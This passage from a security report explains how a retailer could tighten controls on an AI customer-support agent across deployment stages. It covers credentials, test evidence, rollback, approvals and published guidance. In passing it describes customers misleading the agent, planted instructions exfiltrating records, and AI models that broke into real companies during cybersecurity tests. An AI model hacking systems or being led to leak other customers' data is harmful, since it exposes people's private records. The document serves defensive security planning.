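Better logins help the small groups most. If physical security keys cut the yearly risk for each account to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one compromise would fall to 0.5 per cent for the engineers and 20 per cent for the workers, but attackers would still take over about 2,000 customer accounts a year. To lower the chance among the 2 million customer accounts to the 5 per cent that the five engineers started with, the retailer would have to reduce the yearly risk for each account to about 1 in 40 million, and attackers could still open accounts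 of their own.

The design therefore has to assume that some customers' accounts are hostile. At 20,000 compromises a year, attackers take over an account every 26 minutes on average. If each of those accounts could open the whole database, the retailer would probably lose all of it on the first day. With the limit, about 1 per cent of customers lose control of their own record in a year, which is still serious for them but doesn't affect the others.

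The systems behind the agent have to enforce the limit too. If the agent holds one credential for the whole database, a customer who misleads it can reach every record, even if the retailer has carefully restricted the customer's own account. A safer design gives each session a temporary credential that opens only that customer's record. The database then refuses requests for other customers' records, even if the agent has been misled.

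Real accounts are not independent. The 40 call-centre accounts may all rely on one login system, and a thief who breaks into it gets all 40. The retailer should therefore set an hourly cap on the records the whole call centre can open, as well as a cap for each worker. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and attackers will probably try harder to get an engineer's account than a customer's.

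### The transition review

Before a new group gets access, a transition review checks that the system's controls match its new threat model. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. For the support agent, the review has five parts.

#### What to remove

Earlier users often needed tools and credentials that later users could misuse. The engineers may have a debug page that shows the agent's instructions and runs any database query. The retailer should remove this page from the released version rather than just hide it, because someone could turn a hidden page back on. If the whole team shares a key, the retailer should replace it with individual keys and revoke the old one instead of only stopping its use.

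Test data causes two problems. Invented customers' accounts may have simple passwords and unlimited refunds, which a thief could exploit. The released agent may also still be able to search a folder of real conversations that engineers copied for testing. Both kinds of data can remain in backups and logs after someone deletes the originals. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously searching each development environment for secrets in readable text. A final search before the move also makes sense.

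#### What to prove by test

Some tests have a clear pass or fail result. The old key should no longer work. The database should refuse a request for another customer's record, even when the agent makes it. When an administrator closes a call-centre account, its open sessions should end too. A test alert sent at 3 a.m. should reach someone with the authority to turn off refunds.

Tests of the model's behaviour provide weaker evidence. Suppose testers try 300 times to make the agent reveal another customer's address, and it refuses every time. Even if each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a success rule out only success rates above 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 1 per cent, someone who automated 10,000 attempts could expect about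 100 successes, and attackers would repeat the methods that worked. The retailer should therefore rely on the database rather than the model to refuse such requests.

The reviewers also need to know that the system being deployed is the one that was tested. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests recording evaluation results in a signed statement, which lets an organisation prove that it tested a model before using it. OWASP recommends taking a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before deployment and at every update. The same check could cover the agent's instructions and list of tools, which are easier to change than the weights.

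#### Who approves

The engineers know the agent best, but they want to see it in use and won't bear most of the harm if it fails. A lead engineer can approve the move to shared machines. For the next stage, the retailer also needs approval from its heads of support and security, and the call centre should accept its own duties in writing. Booth and colleagues suggest such agreements between the organisations that build a system and those that use it, so that each knows its tasks. A senior executive should approve public release, because usually only someone at that level can accept a risk to every customer or postpone an advertised launch.

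A guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps assign this work by naming the teams most likely to carry out each step. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval.

#### How to roll back

The retailer can return to an older version of the agent, or keep the current version and remove some of its access. If it returns to an older version, it has to restore the model, instructions, tools and permissions together, because an old model combined with a new tool may be untested. The older version may also contain a flaw that an update later fixed.

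Taking away access is usually quicker. The retailer could turn off refunds, or close the agent to customers and let only support workers use it. The retailer needs to rehearse this, because the workers may not be able to keep up with requests. If the agent handles 20,000 requests a day and each of the 220 workers can handle 50, the workers can answer only 11,000. The retailer needs a plan for the other 9,000, or its managers will hesitate to shut the agent off when they should. Neither kind of rollback can recover an address that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

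#### What reopens the threat model

A change to the agent can be as good a reason for another review as a new audience. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents under changes in their tools, models and access to resources, such as web search or code execution. Booth and colleagues suggest considering regular updates to the threat model for new versions of a model after its release.

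| Event | What may no longer be true of the support agent |
|---|---|
| A new tool, such as one that sends email | The agent can send information only to the customer in the conversation |
| A more capable model | The agent is unlikely to find and exploit a weakness in the retailer's systems |
| Internet access | Planted instructions have nowhere outside to send a customer's record |
| A new kind of data, such as payment details | A stolen session exposes only orders and conversations |
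| An incident, or a control that fails a test | The existing controls work as the threat model assumes |

A switch to a more capable model is the easiest change to overlook because the retailer may only have to edit one line of a settings file. If the retailer uses another company's hosted model, that company might make the switch itself. The retailer should ask for a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one. The AI Security Institute overlooked this kind of change when it kept giving its test agents internet access after models had become much better at hacking.

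Not every event needs a full review. A tool that reports the weather to the agent may need only a quick check, while one that sends email creates a way for private data to leave. Reviewers should consider each new tool together with those the agent already has.

### What published guidance says about stages

Most published guidance divides the work by activity, not by who can reach the system. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) uses four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the part of the guide that covers these phases, lists 15 families of controls, 11 of which appear in all four. On this view, a change of phase more often affects how an organisation applies a control than whether it needs one.

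RAND comes closest to dividing controls by audience in the operate phase, where it separates internal use from products for outsiders. But it lists five controls for each, and three appear in both lists: filtering inputs, auditing use of the model, and protecting its interfaces with firewalls and similar barriers. The retailer would need more detail, because checking requests from 220 known workers is very different from checking those from 2 million strangers. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* distinguishes the two audiences somewhat better. For internal use, it recommends limiting a language model's access to other internal services as a defence against insiders.

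The guides differ on when monitoring should begin. RAND first lists runtime monitoring in the deploy phase, though it also recommends continuous security monitoring during evaluation. Booth and colleagues make monitoring development environments a high priority and want alerts when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. Most of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests went unnoticed for weeks or months, which supports starting earlier.

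The NIST guide covers the support agent's first two stages well, but it helps least after release because it deliberately leaves out deployment and operation. It supplements the more general *Secure Software Development Framework*, which NIST is revising. NIST released a preliminary update in December 2025, with new practices for improving processes and making software updates reliable, and planned to finish it by the end of March 2026. In May 2026, the framework's page still listed version 1.1 as final.

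NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. These are grouped by type of system and user rather than by stage, so the support agent could stay in the same category from the laptop to public release.

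The overlays are not ready to use. NIST had planned a public draft of the first one for early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. But in late October 2026, the project page still had only a concept paper and an outline from January. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as software that assesses loan applications, so it would be of limited help with an agent that issues refunds.

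The joint government guidance suits the support agent best because it is about agents and recommends widening their access gradually. It also lists prerequisites for using any agent, including least privilege, temporary credentials, a sandbox and regular tests of the incident response plan. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Taken literally, this rules out the finished support agent, which reads private conversations and issues refunds. The retailer could partly follow this advice by starting the agent on questions about opening hours and deliveries and leaving refunds to people.

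### Whether to apply the strictest controls from the start

The simplest proposal is to build the first prototype under the controls meant for the last stage, so that nobody can forget to tighten them. This would also avoid the disruption that Anthropic and OpenAI faced when they tightened security later. Break-ins can do harm at early stages too, as the one at METR showed.

But some of these controls would do little for a prototype except slow it down. Suppose each of the five engineers tries 20 small changes a day, and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take nearly 17 of the team's 40 working hours each day, mostly on code that the engineers will soon throw away. The engineers would probably start approving changes without reading them, or move the work to machines that the company doesn't control. Other controls, such as a team that reviews suspicious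 customers, would have no use until there are customers.

When to add a control should depend on how hard it would be to add later. Individual identities, temporary credentials, separate storage for each customer's data and logs that show who did what are easy to set up for five people but hard to add to a system that millions use. The retailer should have these from the start of shared development, and preferably earlier, on the laptop. Review of every change, limits on refunds and automated checks on customers can wait until shortly before the stage that needs them, but they have to work before that stage begins because a hostile customer may arrive on the first day.

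RAND and the joint guidance both set minimum controls for every system and add to them. Some projects need a higher minimum. Booth and colleagues suggest considering a ban on all human access to model weights, which would be excessive for the retailer's small model but reasonable for one that can break into computer networks.

### Whether stage is the right measure

A more basic objection is that risk depends on what a system can do and reach, not on how many people use it. The models that broke into real companies during tests had no customers, but they could hack and had an open internet connection. A public program that only tells customers when a shop opens is much safer, even with 2 million users.

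The joint guidance supports this objection. The Australian Signals Directorate says an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Booth and colleagues also expect an organisation's approach to change as a model gains new or greater capabilities. The account calculation supports the objection too. Five engineers who can open every record expose an average of 98,000 records a year, almost five times as many as 2 million customers who can each open only their own.

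Stage still matters when capability and access stay the same. If every account could open the whole database, the yearly chance of losing it would rise from 5 per cent with the engineers to 89 per cent with the support workers. As a rough guide, the harm to expect in a year is:

*n* × *p* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of accounts, *p* is the chance that someone misuses a given account in a year, and *h* is the average harm from each misuse. Moving to a later stage mainly raises *n*, but it may also raise *p* because the retailer knows less about each new user. A more capable model or a new tool mainly raises *h*. The formula leaves out harm that a model causes without anyone misusing an account, as happened in the cybersecurity tests. That danger can be high even when *n* is zero.

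The formula also does not account for who suffers the harm. Customers did not choose the risk, which is a reason to require more senior approval at later stages even if the expected harm is the same.

Capability and access are better guides than stage to how strict the controls should be. Stage is most useful as a reminder to review them, because a company always knows when it is about to admit a new group of people but may not notice that a model has become more dangerous. The retailer can therefore schedule a review at each new stage and whenever the agent gains a tool, a better model or a new connection. Testing a model with strong hacking abilities on the shared cluster requires a sealed network and live monitoring, even though the support agent on the next machine may need neither.
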